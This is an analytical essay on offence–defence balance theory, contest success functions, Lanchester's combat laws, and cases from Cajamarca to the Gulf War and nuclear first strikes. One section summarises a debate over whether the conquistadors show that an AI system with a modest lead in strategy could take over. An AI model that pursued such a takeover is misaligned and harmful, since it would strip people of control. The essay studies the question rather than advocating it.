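# Whether a More Capable Attacker Can Win Outright or Only Stay Ahead of a Defender

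## What it means to win outright, and how the offence–defence balance is measured

The offence–defence balance is the cost of an attack relative to the cost of the defence it must overcome, for a stated objective and stated opponents. The idea comes from the study of war. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments tried and failed to agree limits on "offensive" weapons. Some of the earliest writing on the subject expressed the hope behind such limits, that there would be fewer wars if conquest were harder (Lynn-Jones, 2001, *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*). Scholars have since used the balance to explain alliances, arms races and the outbreak of the First World War, and more recently writers on computer security have begun to use it too.

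A stronger attacker outpaces a defender when its lead improves its odds but the defender can cancel that lead by committing more resources or adapting. It dominates when it wins almost surely, whatever the defender does within its means. A defender can also dominate, if attacks fail almost surely whatever the attacker does within its own means. Knowing that an attack takes few resources is not enough to tell whether a strong attacker wins outright.

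Researchers also call a contest "offence-dominant" if a given sum buys more when spent on attack than on defence, and "defence-dominant" if the reverse is true. Having this advantage does not guarantee victory to either side. For example, a rich enough attacker may dominate in a defence-dominant contest.

### A test for domination

Whether an attacker dominates a defender or only outpaces it depends on how the attacker's chance of success changes as its lead grows, with the defender held at its maximum achievable strength. If the chance approaches certainty at a lead the attacker can reach, the attacker dominates. If it levels off at, say, 40 per cent, further strength doesn't help the attacker and neither side dominates. If it stays near zero, the defender dominates.

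This test works only if the defender spends as much as it can and makes the best choices available, because a win against a careless defender doesn't show that a competent one would lose. The test also needs a stated objective, a time period (a defender can adapt more in ten years than in an afternoon) and a threshold for "almost surely", such as 99 per cent.

A capability lead is the amount by which one side exceeds the other in quantity, skill or speed. It also matters which of these is growing, because they do not substitute for one another. A thief with a stolen bank card might have to guess a four-digit code at a machine that keeps the card after three wrong tries. If the code is random, the thief's chance is 3 in 10,000, however fast the thief types. Skill helps only if owners choose their own codes and many choose birthdays, and the bank can remove that advantage by issuing random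 codes. A gang with ten thousand cards has no better chance with any one card, but it should expect to get into about three accounts. The bank's defence is therefore much weaker against a gang willing to rob any cardholder than against a thief trying to rob a particular one.

### From Jervis to an investment ratio

The modern concept of the offence–defence balance goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* asked when one state can make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe. Jervis separated two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb an attack.

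Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) observe in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that most later writers kept the comparison of spending but dropped the timing. They quote Lynn-Jones's 1995 definition of the balance as the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's that the attacker needs for victory. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat one that has put $1 million into defence, the balance is 3:1. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed a very similar measure in 1998, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

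Garfinkel and Dafoe point out an easily missed difference between the two definitions. Under Lynn-Jones's, a single spending ratio is necessary and sufficient for victory, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, it must need $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann tie the ratio to what the defender has deployed, so it can change as the defender spends more.

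Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, gives two measures of the offence–defence balance. One is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources. The other is the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. Van Evera says that conquering is almost never easier than defending, and so uses "offense dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual. Under the stricter definition used here, a contest in which the attacker needs a 3:1 resource advantage is defence-dominant, as are nearly all wars of conquest.

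Glaser and Kaufmann argued for treating first-strike advantage, the subject of Jervis's timing question, as a separate concept from the offence–defence balance, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. Two duellists with identical pistols, for example, have spent the same sum, but the outcome depends almost entirely on who fires first, which an investment ratio would not show. The remedies also differ. A defender facing an unfavourable investment ratio needs more money or a cheaper defence, while one exposed to a first strike needs warning or forces that survive it. A lead in speed is different from both, because it can help at every exchange, whereas the first move happens only once.

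The value of striking first depends on how large a force advantage conquest requires. Van Evera imagines a surprise strike that turns a force ratio of 2 to 1 against the attacker into 2 to 1 in its favour. This gains the attacker little if conquest requires a 3 to 1 advantage, but it decides the war if conquest requires only 1.5 to 1.

### Contest success functions

An investment ratio reduces a contest to one number. Garfinkel and Dafoe start from something fuller, a contest success function, which is a formula giving the attacker's expected success from what each side invests:

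E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and S the degree of success. Investment can be measured in dollars, units of military capability or welfare lost. Success can be measured as the area of territory taken, its economic value, or a yes or no, in which case the function F gives the probability of winning. This function yields two measures of the balance.

Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker's chance of winning is A/(A + 3D), so that a dollar of defence counts for three dollars of attack. The first measure, **ratio-for-success**, fixes a level of success S* and finds the cheapest attack that reaches it:

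R_S*(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

If the defender spends $1 million, the attacker must spend $3 million for an even chance of winning, so the ratio-for-success is 1/3. This is the inverse of Lynn-Jones's 3:1, because Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's spending by the attacker's so that a larger number means an easier attack. For a 90 per cent chance, the attacker must spend $27 million, and the ratio drops to 1/27. The ratio changes here only because the required chance of success does, which is reason enough to distrust any balance quoted without that threshold.

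The second measure, **success-from-a-ratio**, works in the other direction. It fixes R*, the defender's investment as a multiple of the attacker's, and reads off how well the attacker does:

F_R*(D) = F(D/R*, D)

If both sides spend $1 million, R* is 1 and the attacker wins a quarter of the time. If the attacker spends $10 million against the same defence, R* is 1/10 and its chance of winning is 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Van Evera's question about an aggressor with comparable resources is a case of this measure. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, once inverted, is a ratio-for-success with S* set at certainty. No finite sum guarantees a win in this example, so their ratio would be undefined. The same problem arises in any contest that involves luck, so a definition of domination can only require winning "almost surely".

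In this invented contest, both measures stay the same however much the defender spends, provided the attacker's spending keeps pace. Real contests may not behave like that. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall, which is far more than twice as good when it covers the whole border as when it covers half, because an attacker can go round the half-wall. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian frontier, apparently partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in its 1940 plan.

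Their model of a ground invasion quantifies the effect. The front has ten points, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through there. No more than one unit of force can be used effectively at any point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates its force at as many points as it can fill. Success is measured by how much force gets through. With two units on each side, the defender has 0.2 at every point, the attacker fills two points and loses 0.4 at each, and 1.2 units get through. With four units on each side, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do.

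The same formula can be used for the domination test. If the defender stays at four units while the attacker grows without limit, the breakthrough rises to two units and stops there, because the attacker can fill all ten points but can fit only one unit into each. If the defender has five units, an attacker of any size gets nothing through. The defender then dominates, and this result depends on the limit to crowding. Garfinkel and Dafoe find some evidence of such a limit in the Normandy landings of 1944, where congestion hampered the Allies on Sword Beach.

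The result also assumes that the battle has a single round, so it doesn't cover an attacker that can wear the line down with repeated waves. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds would not usually change how the balance shifts as both sides grow, though they had not explored this in depth. That seems plausible for evenly matched forces, but much less so for an attacker with ten times the defender's force.

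In this model, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. The same pattern appears in a model of software flaws, where the defender eventually reaches saturation, having covered nearly every point of attack. Other theorists find it more convenient to take the balance as given. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024), for instance, treats it as a parameter and works out how states' behaviour changes as it varies. That is reasonable for studying why states fight, but it leaves out how the balance changes when both sides grow.

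### How decisive a lead is

Neither of Garfinkel and Dafoe's measures is designed to show how quickly the odds improve as a lead grows. Economists who study contests often use a formula in which this has a symbol of its own:

p = r^m / (1 + r^m)

Here p is the attacker's chance of winning, and r is its lead, meaning its investment divided by the defender's. The exponent m sets how decisive a lead is. When the two sides invest equally, r = 1 and p is one half whatever the value of m, but at other values of r, p depends heavily on m.

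| Exponent m | Chance of winning with a twofold lead | Chance of winning with a tenfold lead | Lead needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.76 | about 9,800 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 99 |
| 5 | 0.97 | above 0.9999 | about 2.5 |

A low exponent suits contests that involve a lot of luck, while a high one suits contests where advantages compound. In Lanchester's laws of combat, for example, the side with more guns also loses fewer of them.

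Whether the attacker dominates depends on both the exponent and the defender's budget. If the attacker has a tenfold lead and the defender can at most double its spending, the lead falls to fivefold. With an exponent of 0.5, this lowers the attacker's chance of winning from 0.76 to 0.69. With an exponent of 5, the chance is still 0.9997, and the attacker dominates. If the defender could raise its spending tenfold, the odds would return to even at every exponent, and the attacker would only be outpacing it. A high exponent favours whichever side spends more. At m = 5, a defender that outspends its attacker two to one holds the attacker's chance to about 3 per cent.

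The formula has no term for the offence–defence balance, but replacing r with br adds one, where b is the value of an attacking dollar relative to a defending one. If b is one third, the contest is defence-dominant, yet with an exponent of 5 an attacker with a tenfold lead wins 99.8 per cent of the time. If b is 3, the contest is offence-dominant, but with an exponent of 0.5 an attacker with the same lead wins only about 85 per cent of the time. A favourable balance and domination are therefore different properties, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

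The formula has two limitations that matter for the domination test. With any positive exponent, p approaches 1 as the lead grows without bound, so the formula cannot describe the bank card, where the thief's odds stop improving. It also depends only on the ratio between the two sides, so doubling both investments changes nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe object to this same assumption in Lynn-Jones's definition. The formula is useful for showing what decisiveness is, but determining whether a given contest has a ceiling requires knowledge of that contest.

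### Objections to measuring the balance

Critics have long doubted that the balance can be quantified in practice. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reports the complaint that the investment ratio is "inherently unmeasurable", and describes how some scholars instead count things such as attacker casualties per defender or per unit of territory taken. Those figures exist for real wars, but they record outcomes, which depend on the luck and competence of the combatants as well as the difficulty of attack.

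Lynn-Jones concedes that the balance of technology probably cannot be measured directly, but compares it to inflation or the fuel economy of cars, where an arbitrary measure is still useful for tracking trends. He proposes an annual exercise at the US Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on any existing conventional weapons. The attacking commander's budget rises with each repetition of the exercise until the attacker wins a set share of the time. That share could be 70, 90 or 100 per cent, provided it stays the same from year to year. If the army would not host the exercise, a computer simulation could replace it.

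This comes close to the test for domination, but Lynn-Jones fixes the defender's budget at a convenient figure, while the test requires the most the defender could afford. The attacker might also never reach 90 per cent at any price. The exercise would then yield no ratio, but it would reveal a ceiling, which is more valuable for the question of winning outright. Lynn-Jones admits that the method would also struggle with past eras and could not recover what leaders at the time believed about the balance.

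Another objection is that there is no single thing to measure. Blagden distinguishes "core" definitions, which count only technology, from "broad" ones, which add geography, force size, diplomacy and domestic politics. Van Evera's definition is broad, and Lynn-Jones cites critics who complain that it includes so much that its main prediction, more war when conquest is easy, becomes true by definition. Under one of the four rival definitions that Lynn-Jones sets out, military skill and the way states use their forces matter most, rather than technology. Because these vary from state to state, the balance under this definition exists only between a particular pair of opponents.

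Lynn-Jones proposes accepting that there are several balances, each with its own theory, instead of looking for a single one. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly define a balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. That seems right, and it creates no difficulty for the domination test, which already requires a named attacker, a named defender and a stated aim. But because skill matters too, two armies with equal budgets can have very different chances of winning, so a lead measured in dollars may not be the lead that decides the contest.

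Offensive realists, who hold that states seek as much power as they can get, make a more sweeping criticism. They argue that sorting forces into offensive and defensive is meaningless because states can turn most weapons to either use. Blagden agrees that a state's choice of weapons is not a reliable sign of peaceful intent. But a state that wants to attack must still judge whether it can do so with acceptable losses, and that depends on technology and geography. Blagden therefore treats the offence–defence balance as an intervening variable, which does not create hostility but affects whether hostile states go to war. This reply is adequate for present purposes, because one side's attack can be likely or unlikely to succeed even when both sides own the same tanks.

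Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, disputes the assumption, held by many officials and analysts, that attackers have the advantage in computer networks. She argues that the offence–defence balance exists only for specific operations between specific adversaries, and that it should compare each side's benefits minus its costs. Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Although breaking into computers can be cheap, sabotaging the centrifuges took detailed knowledge of the plant, much of it held in engineers' heads, and human spies to gather it. Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

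Slayton also warns against considering only the costs, since the attackers and the defender both valued the programme's fate at far more than they spent on it. The value each side places on the outcome affects how much it is willing to invest, and these investments are the A and D in a contest success function. The function itself describes what the investments achieve, and the evidence on this from computer networks is divided. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's.

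Slayton attributes most of attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders, such as failing to scan for flaws and update software. If this is right, many successful break-ins happened because attackers outpaced defenders who had not yet taken precautions within their means.

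## One-sided wars: Peru in 1532 and Iraq in 1991

Careless defence also contributed to two of the most lopsided victories on record, in Peru in 1532 and Iraq in 1991, where the attacker routed a large army and lost very few soldiers. To judge whether a better defender could have held out, we need to know roughly how far numbers can make up for quality in battle.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote down two equations for a battle in which every soldier can aim at any enemy. Suppose that a red army has R soldiers and a green army has G. Each red soldier puts r greens out of action per hour, and each green soldier puts g reds out of action. Then:

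dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Each army's losses therefore depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other, which removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives:

rR² − gG² = constant

Under the square law, an army's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers, and the army that starts with more strength wins. If 1,000 reds fight 500 equally good greens, the difference between the squares is 750,000. That difference stays constant as both sides take losses, so when the last green falls, the number of reds left is its square root, or about 866. The reds have lost about 134 soldiers and the greens 500.

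With half as many soldiers, the greens have a quarter of the strength, so each of their soldiers would need to be four times as effective for the greens to draw. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that at exactly four times, both armies shrink towards nothing together.

Lanchester's linear law covers fights in which an army cannot bring all its numbers to bear. In hand-to-hand combat along a narrow front, extra men wait behind the line. When artillery fires blindly into an area, its kills depend on how many targets are there as well as on how many guns are firing:

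dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG

Now R and G both cancel in the division, and rR − gG stays constant. Under this law, 1,000 reds beat 500 equally effective greens with 500 left, and the greens need to be only twice as effective to draw. A small increase in numbers can make up for poor skill under the square law, but *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that this is not true under the linear law.

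A small but skilled army should therefore avoid fighting the whole enemy force at once. In MacKay's example, the reds have twice as many soldiers, but each green soldier is three times as effective, so the reds win if everyone fights at once. If the greens can fight the reds one half at a time, the greens win with nearly 60 per cent of their force left. Splitting an army into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N.

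Neither law predicts real battles well. MacKay reports that fitting a general version to past battles produced a wide range of exponents. One analysis of many battles implies an exponent of about 0.7, where 2 would be the square law and 1 the linear law. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the mismatch to the many chance events in combat. The laws are more useful for estimating the advantage in quality that a known result would have required.

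### The ambush at Cajamarca

In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro led 168 Spaniards, 62 of them on horseback, into the town of Cajamarca in the Andes. They had four small cannons and about a dozen early muskets. The Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose generals had just beaten his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war, was camped nearby with an army of perhaps 80,000.

Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town square. The emperor left his warriors outside the town and came with an estimated 3,000 to 8,000 attendants, who carried little more than small ceremonial axes. The Spaniards hid in the buildings around the square. When Atahualpa rejected a friar's demand that he accept Christianity and the Spanish king, they opened fire and charged. They killed at least 2,000 people and took the emperor alive. Most accounts record no Spanish soldiers killed. The army outside fled without fighting.

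If 5,000 Incas were in the square, they outnumbered the Spaniards by about 30 to 1. By the square law, each Spaniard would have had to be nearly 900 times as effective as each Inca for an even fight, and about 227,000 times as effective against the whole army of 80,000. No weapon of 1532 provided an advantage that large.

However, the square law may not apply here. MacKay shows that when a small and far superior force faces a mass, the linear law can apply at least early on, because every member of the small force has targets within reach while the mass cannot use its numbers. The required advantage against 5,000 people then falls to about 30, which is believable for armoured horsemen among unarmed people in a walled square. The required advantage against 80,000 armed veterans would still be nearly 500. Attrition can therefore account for the massacre, but not for the flight of an army that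 the Spaniards had hardly harmed.

Atahualpa's capture explains much more. He was the only person who could command the whole Inca army, and many of his senior commanders died around him. His soldiers may also have held back for fear that the Spaniards would kill him. Pizarro then issued orders through him for months before executing him in July 1533.

Surprise made the capture of Atahualpa possible. Steel, horses and guns allowed so few Spaniards to survive it, and these advantages remained useful in later battles. But the Spaniards could still be beaten, and in 1536 Inca forces wiped out four columns of their reinforcements.

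An epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed Atahualpa's father and his father's chosen heir a few years earlier, which set off the civil war. The war left Pizarro with many potential allies among Huáscar's supporters and the peoples the Incas had conquered. When he marched on the capital, Cuzco, in late 1533, he had fewer than 300 Spaniards and perhaps 40,000 local allies.

Atahualpa could easily have prevented the ambush at Cajamarca by bringing armed men into the square or by staying in his camp. Because the Inca defended themselves so poorly that day, the ambush is weak evidence of whether 168 Spaniards could dominate their army. The speed of the wider conquest is harder to dismiss, since a similarly fast conquest happened elsewhere.

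### The conquistadors as precedents for takeover

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a small party with a modest lead can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly. He was answering people who thought an AI system, or any other single party, would need more power than everyone else combined to take over.

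He also relied on two cases besides Pizarro's. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and brought down the Aztec empire of several million people within about two years. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized a string of ports that gave Portugal a grip on Indian Ocean trade. Several of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

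Kokotajlo thought that technology only partly explained this. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guessed that the rest of the explanation was the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. He inferred that an AI system might need only a similar advantage over its opponents, rather than godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion.

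Matthew Barnett, in a reply to the essay, objected that the conquests in the Americas succeeded mainly because of disease, since the population had no immunity to smallpox. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Incas or Aztecs. He added that Afonso mostly took trading ports rather than whole civilisations. Barnett accepted that small groups can seize large territories, but denied that the conquests showed that a small lead in technology or strategy is enough by itself.

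Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even a 90 per cent fall in population would have left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than 90 per cent. Kokotajlo then questioned the figure, saying he thought about half the Inca population had died by the time Pizarro arrived. He also pointed out that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and won important allies before smallpox struck.

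For a time Kokotajlo limited the claim to periods of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again said that his overall opinion had not changed.

The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo, at least in Mexico, but the role of local allies makes it hard to call these victories by a small force. When Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up at most slightly more than 1 per cent of his army. Kokotajlo fairly counts recruiting allies as part of the invaders' skill, but their recruitment also depended on the Aztecs having so many enemies nearby. The conquests are good evidence that a party can start with a tiny share of the total resources and win, but much weaker evidence that it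 could beat a united defender.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and early in 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) set out to explain why the coalition's losses were so low. It had 795,000 troops, and 240 of them died, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its rapid victory of 1967 was more than ten times as high. Even the best published forecast of coalition casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

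Biddle examined one battle in detail. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley fighting vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one of the Americans' 68 vehicles and killed one soldier.

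By the square law, each American vehicle would have been about 95 times as effective as each Iraqi one, though this figure is very rough because a second American loss would halve it. But both sides were armed and fighting, unlike at Cajamarca, so an advantage in quality could in principle explain the result.

The usual explanation in 1991 was that advanced weapons had won the war. Critics answered that the Iraqis were outnumbered, incompetent or unwilling to fight. Biddle found evidence against each of these as a sufficient cause:

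- About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the six-week air campaign, and some Republican Guard units counterattacked.
- At the Battle of Medina Ridge, an Iraqi brigade faced an American force of about its own size, and was wiped out without killing a single American.
- US Marines with 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than the army did with its newest ones.
- At the US Army's training centre in California, units with the newest tanks regularly lost mock battles to a highly skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet-type tanks.

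Biddle argues that the new weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. At 73 Easting, the Iraqis had parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stood out on the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. The Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, many crews were sheltering away from their vehicles, and they took the first explosions for another air raid. In one sector, 18 minutes passed before American troops saw any return fire.

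### Refighting the battle by computer

To test this explanation, Biddle used an unusually detailed record of the battle. Researchers had surveyed the battlefield, interviewed participants and reconstructed the movements of individual vehicles. Analysts then refought the battle in Janus, an army simulation that models individual weapons and includes chance. The base case kept the historical technology and American formation, as well as two Iraqi errors, the poor positions and the lack of warning. In the other cases, the analysts corrected Iraqi errors, removed American technology or spread out the American formation.

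| Case | American technology | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| A | Thermal sights and air supremacy | None | Almost 50 |
| B | Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| C | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| D | Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
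| E | Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| F | Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| G (American units strung out) | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | More than 25 |

Correcting the Iraqi positions alone raised American losses by three vehicles, and correcting the warning alone made almost no difference. Correcting both raised American losses by nearly 50 vehicles, far more than the two separate effects combined, and cut Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. By the square law, an American vehicle in that case was little more effective than an Iraqi one.

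Thermal sights let American gunners see through the sandstorm from more than 1,600 metres beyond the range of Iraqi optics. The sights could not detect a tank hidden below ground level, so their long range was useless if the Iraqis stayed hidden until the Americans came close. But if the Iraqis made either mistake, the Americans could destroy most of them before they fired back. Biddle concluded that technology and differences in skill multiplied each other's effects.

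In the case without Iraqi errors, the simulated Iraqi army is much better than the real one. Janus simulates troops who perform to American standards unless an analyst programs in a mistake, so the Iraqis in this case also have good gunnery, maintenance and coordination. Iraq could not have bought these skills in the months before the war. The US Army ran its own version with less thorough improvements to the Iraqi positions, and its results were much closer to those with one error left in.

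The simulated Americans also followed their historical movements in every case. An officer from the battle told Biddle that his plan would have been the same in any of them, but that plan was made before contact. A real commander who had lost ten vehicles would probably have stopped and called for aircraft or artillery, so the simulated loss of almost 50 vehicles may be too high. The comparison between cases is more convincing than any single total.

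### Rival explanations of the Gulf War

*Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) answers four critics. Daryl Press argued that skill and technology were each enough to produce a one-sided victory, so neither was necessary. At Burqan, Marines without the newest equipment had beaten back an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, American tanks had won at close range, where Iraqi gunners should have had their best chance. Thomas Keaney gave more weight to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that the coalition won because it knew much more about what was happening.

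Biddle replied that Burqan was mainly a defensive battle, and defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only 4 to 11 hits in total, so the battle was hardly a test against skilled opponents. The Iraqi tanks still destroyed four of the most advanced American tanks, so those tanks were not invulnerable.

These replies are persuasive about casualties. But Biddle says explicitly that he is explaining the coalition's low loss rate, not its victory, which surprised nobody. Press's view could be wrong about the loss rate and still be right about the victory. A more skilful Iraqi army might have killed thousands of coalition soldiers and still lost Kuwait. Given the army Iraq could field in 1991, the coalition almost certainly dominated the contest for Kuwait, and Iraqi mistakes determined how many soldiers it lost.

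### Winning a battle and holding a country

Garfinkel and Dafoe stress that the offence–defence balance depends on the attacker's objective. Winning a battle, destroying an army and holding a country therefore need separate tests, since an attacker can dominate at one and fail at the next.

In Peru, the Spaniards installed Manco Inca, another half-brother of Atahualpa, as a puppet emperor. He rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for ten months. In January 1537 he defeated a force of 100 Spaniards and perhaps 30,000 local allies at Ollantaytambo. But he could not retake Cuzco, and he withdrew to the remote, mountainous region of Vilcabamba, where an independent Inca state lasted until 1572. Spain did eventually win outright, but it took 40 years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an afternoon. By then Spain had sent many more soldiers than Pizarro brought to Cajamarca, and epidemics had killed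 much of the Inca population.

In 1991 the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) credits the United States with a quick victory at limited cost, but argues that the country's haphazard handling of the war's end damaged its policy goals.

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it took Baghdad in about three weeks. Nearly 4,500 American service members died in Iraq between the invasion and the withdrawal at the end of 2011, the great majority of them after Baghdad fell. Insurgents avoided the kind of battle that the Americans had won easily. They hid among civilians and planted roadside bombs, which gave tank gunners few targets. Although much weaker, the insurgents had adapted cheaply. They did not win outright either, since the government that emerged from the occupation survived.

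Russia's attack on Kyiv in February 2022 failed at an earlier stage. Russia had a much larger army and air force than Ukraine, and apparently expected the Ukrainian government to collapse within days. Its airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside the capital, but could not secure it in time to fly in reinforcements. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv, the Ukrainian army kept fighting, and long Russian columns stalled on the roads. By early April the Russians had left the Kyiv region.

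Like Pizarro's plan, Russia's plan to take Kyiv relied partly on paralysing the government before the army could respond. Pizarro captured Atahualpa, but Russia did not capture Zelensky, and its attack failed. The failure shows that a large numerical advantage can be of little use to an attacker that uses it badly. It is weaker evidence that Russia could not have taken Kyiv, because a better-prepared attack with the same forces might have succeeded.

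## Nuclear first strikes and missile defence

A country that tried to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons and missed a few could lose its largest cities the same day, whereas Russia, after failing to take Kyiv, was able to pull its troops back and fight on elsewhere. Strategists call retaliation with the surviving weapons a second strike. If two countries can each retaliate no matter what the other does first, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction, and neither gains by attacking.

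To disarm its rival, the attacker must destroy every weapon that could reach it, while the defender needs only a few of those weapons to survive. Scholars disagree about how few. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), an exchange of letters between Jeffrey Lantis, Tom Sauer, James Wirtz and two scholars they criticised, Sauer argues that a single accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough. He can hardly imagine a dispute in which the United States would accept the certain loss of a major city.

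### Destroying 200 silos

Suppose the defender keeps 200 missiles in separate underground silos, and the attacker has the same chance p of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The attacker's chance of destroying them all is p²⁰⁰. If p is 96 per cent, that chance is about 0.03 per cent, and on average eight missiles survive. If p is 99.9 per cent, it is about 82 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of failing at any one silo must be no more than about 1 in 20,000.

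The attacker can aim several warheads at each silo. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, and warheads fail independently, every extra one cuts the silo's chance of survival to a tenth of what it was.

| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Chance of destroying each silo | Chance of destroying all 200 | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 90% | almost zero | 20 |
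| 2 | 400 | 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 3 | 600 | 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 800 | 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

The need to hit every target therefore does not cap a rich attacker's chance of success. With five warheads per silo, that chance would exceed 99 per cent.

The defender can respond by building more silos. If it doubles them from 200 to 400, an attacker firing three warheads at each needs 1,200 warheads instead of 600, and its chance of destroying every silo still falls from 82 to 67 per cent. China has been enlarging its nuclear force and building underground facilities. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which favours putting more warheads on American missiles, judged that the roughly 1,660 strategic warheads the United States had deployed probably could not threaten all the new Chinese targets.

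Extra warheads are useless against a hidden weapon that the attacker cannot find. If one submarine has a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden, the attacker's chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many warheads it owns. If the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of ten hidden launchers, its chance of finding all ten is 35 per cent.

Even a recent sighting of a weapon becomes less useful once the weapon moves. Suppose a satellite spots a truck carrying a missile, and the truck drives off at 60 kilometres an hour. Half an hour later it could be anywhere within 30 kilometres. If one warhead disables any truck within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 100 warheads to cover that circle, and at least 400 if the truck drives twice as fast. The attacker would need fewer if the truck had to keep to roads or if a second sighting narrowed the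 search area.

### Errors that warheads share

The table above depends on warheads failing independently. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, examined that assumption when many American planners feared a Soviet strike on their 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The most accurate Soviet warheads had an estimated 63 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, so two had an 86 per cent chance. If only three-quarters of Soviet missiles worked properly, the figure for two warheads fell to 72 per cent:

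1 − (1 − 0.75 × 0.63)² ≈ 0.72

Bunn and Tsipis then considered errors that many warheads would share. A missile's guidance computer relies on a model of the Earth's gravity, and errors in that model would affect missiles from neighbouring silos in much the same way. Winds over a missile field would push the arriving warheads in the same direction. Random misses largely average out over 2,000 warheads, but an error common to all of them does not.

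Peacetime tests could not rule out such an error. The United States typically test-flew a new intercontinental missile 25 to 30 times in the first stage of its deployment. These flights went from California to a Pacific atoll, which is not the route the missile would fly in a war. The blast from one warhead could also destroy the next one aimed at the same silo. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American silos.

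That estimate is out of date because missiles have become more accurate since 1983, but a shared fault would still limit an attacker. If one flaw has a 5 per cent chance of spoiling the whole attack, adding more warheads with the same flaw cannot raise the chance of success above 95 per cent.

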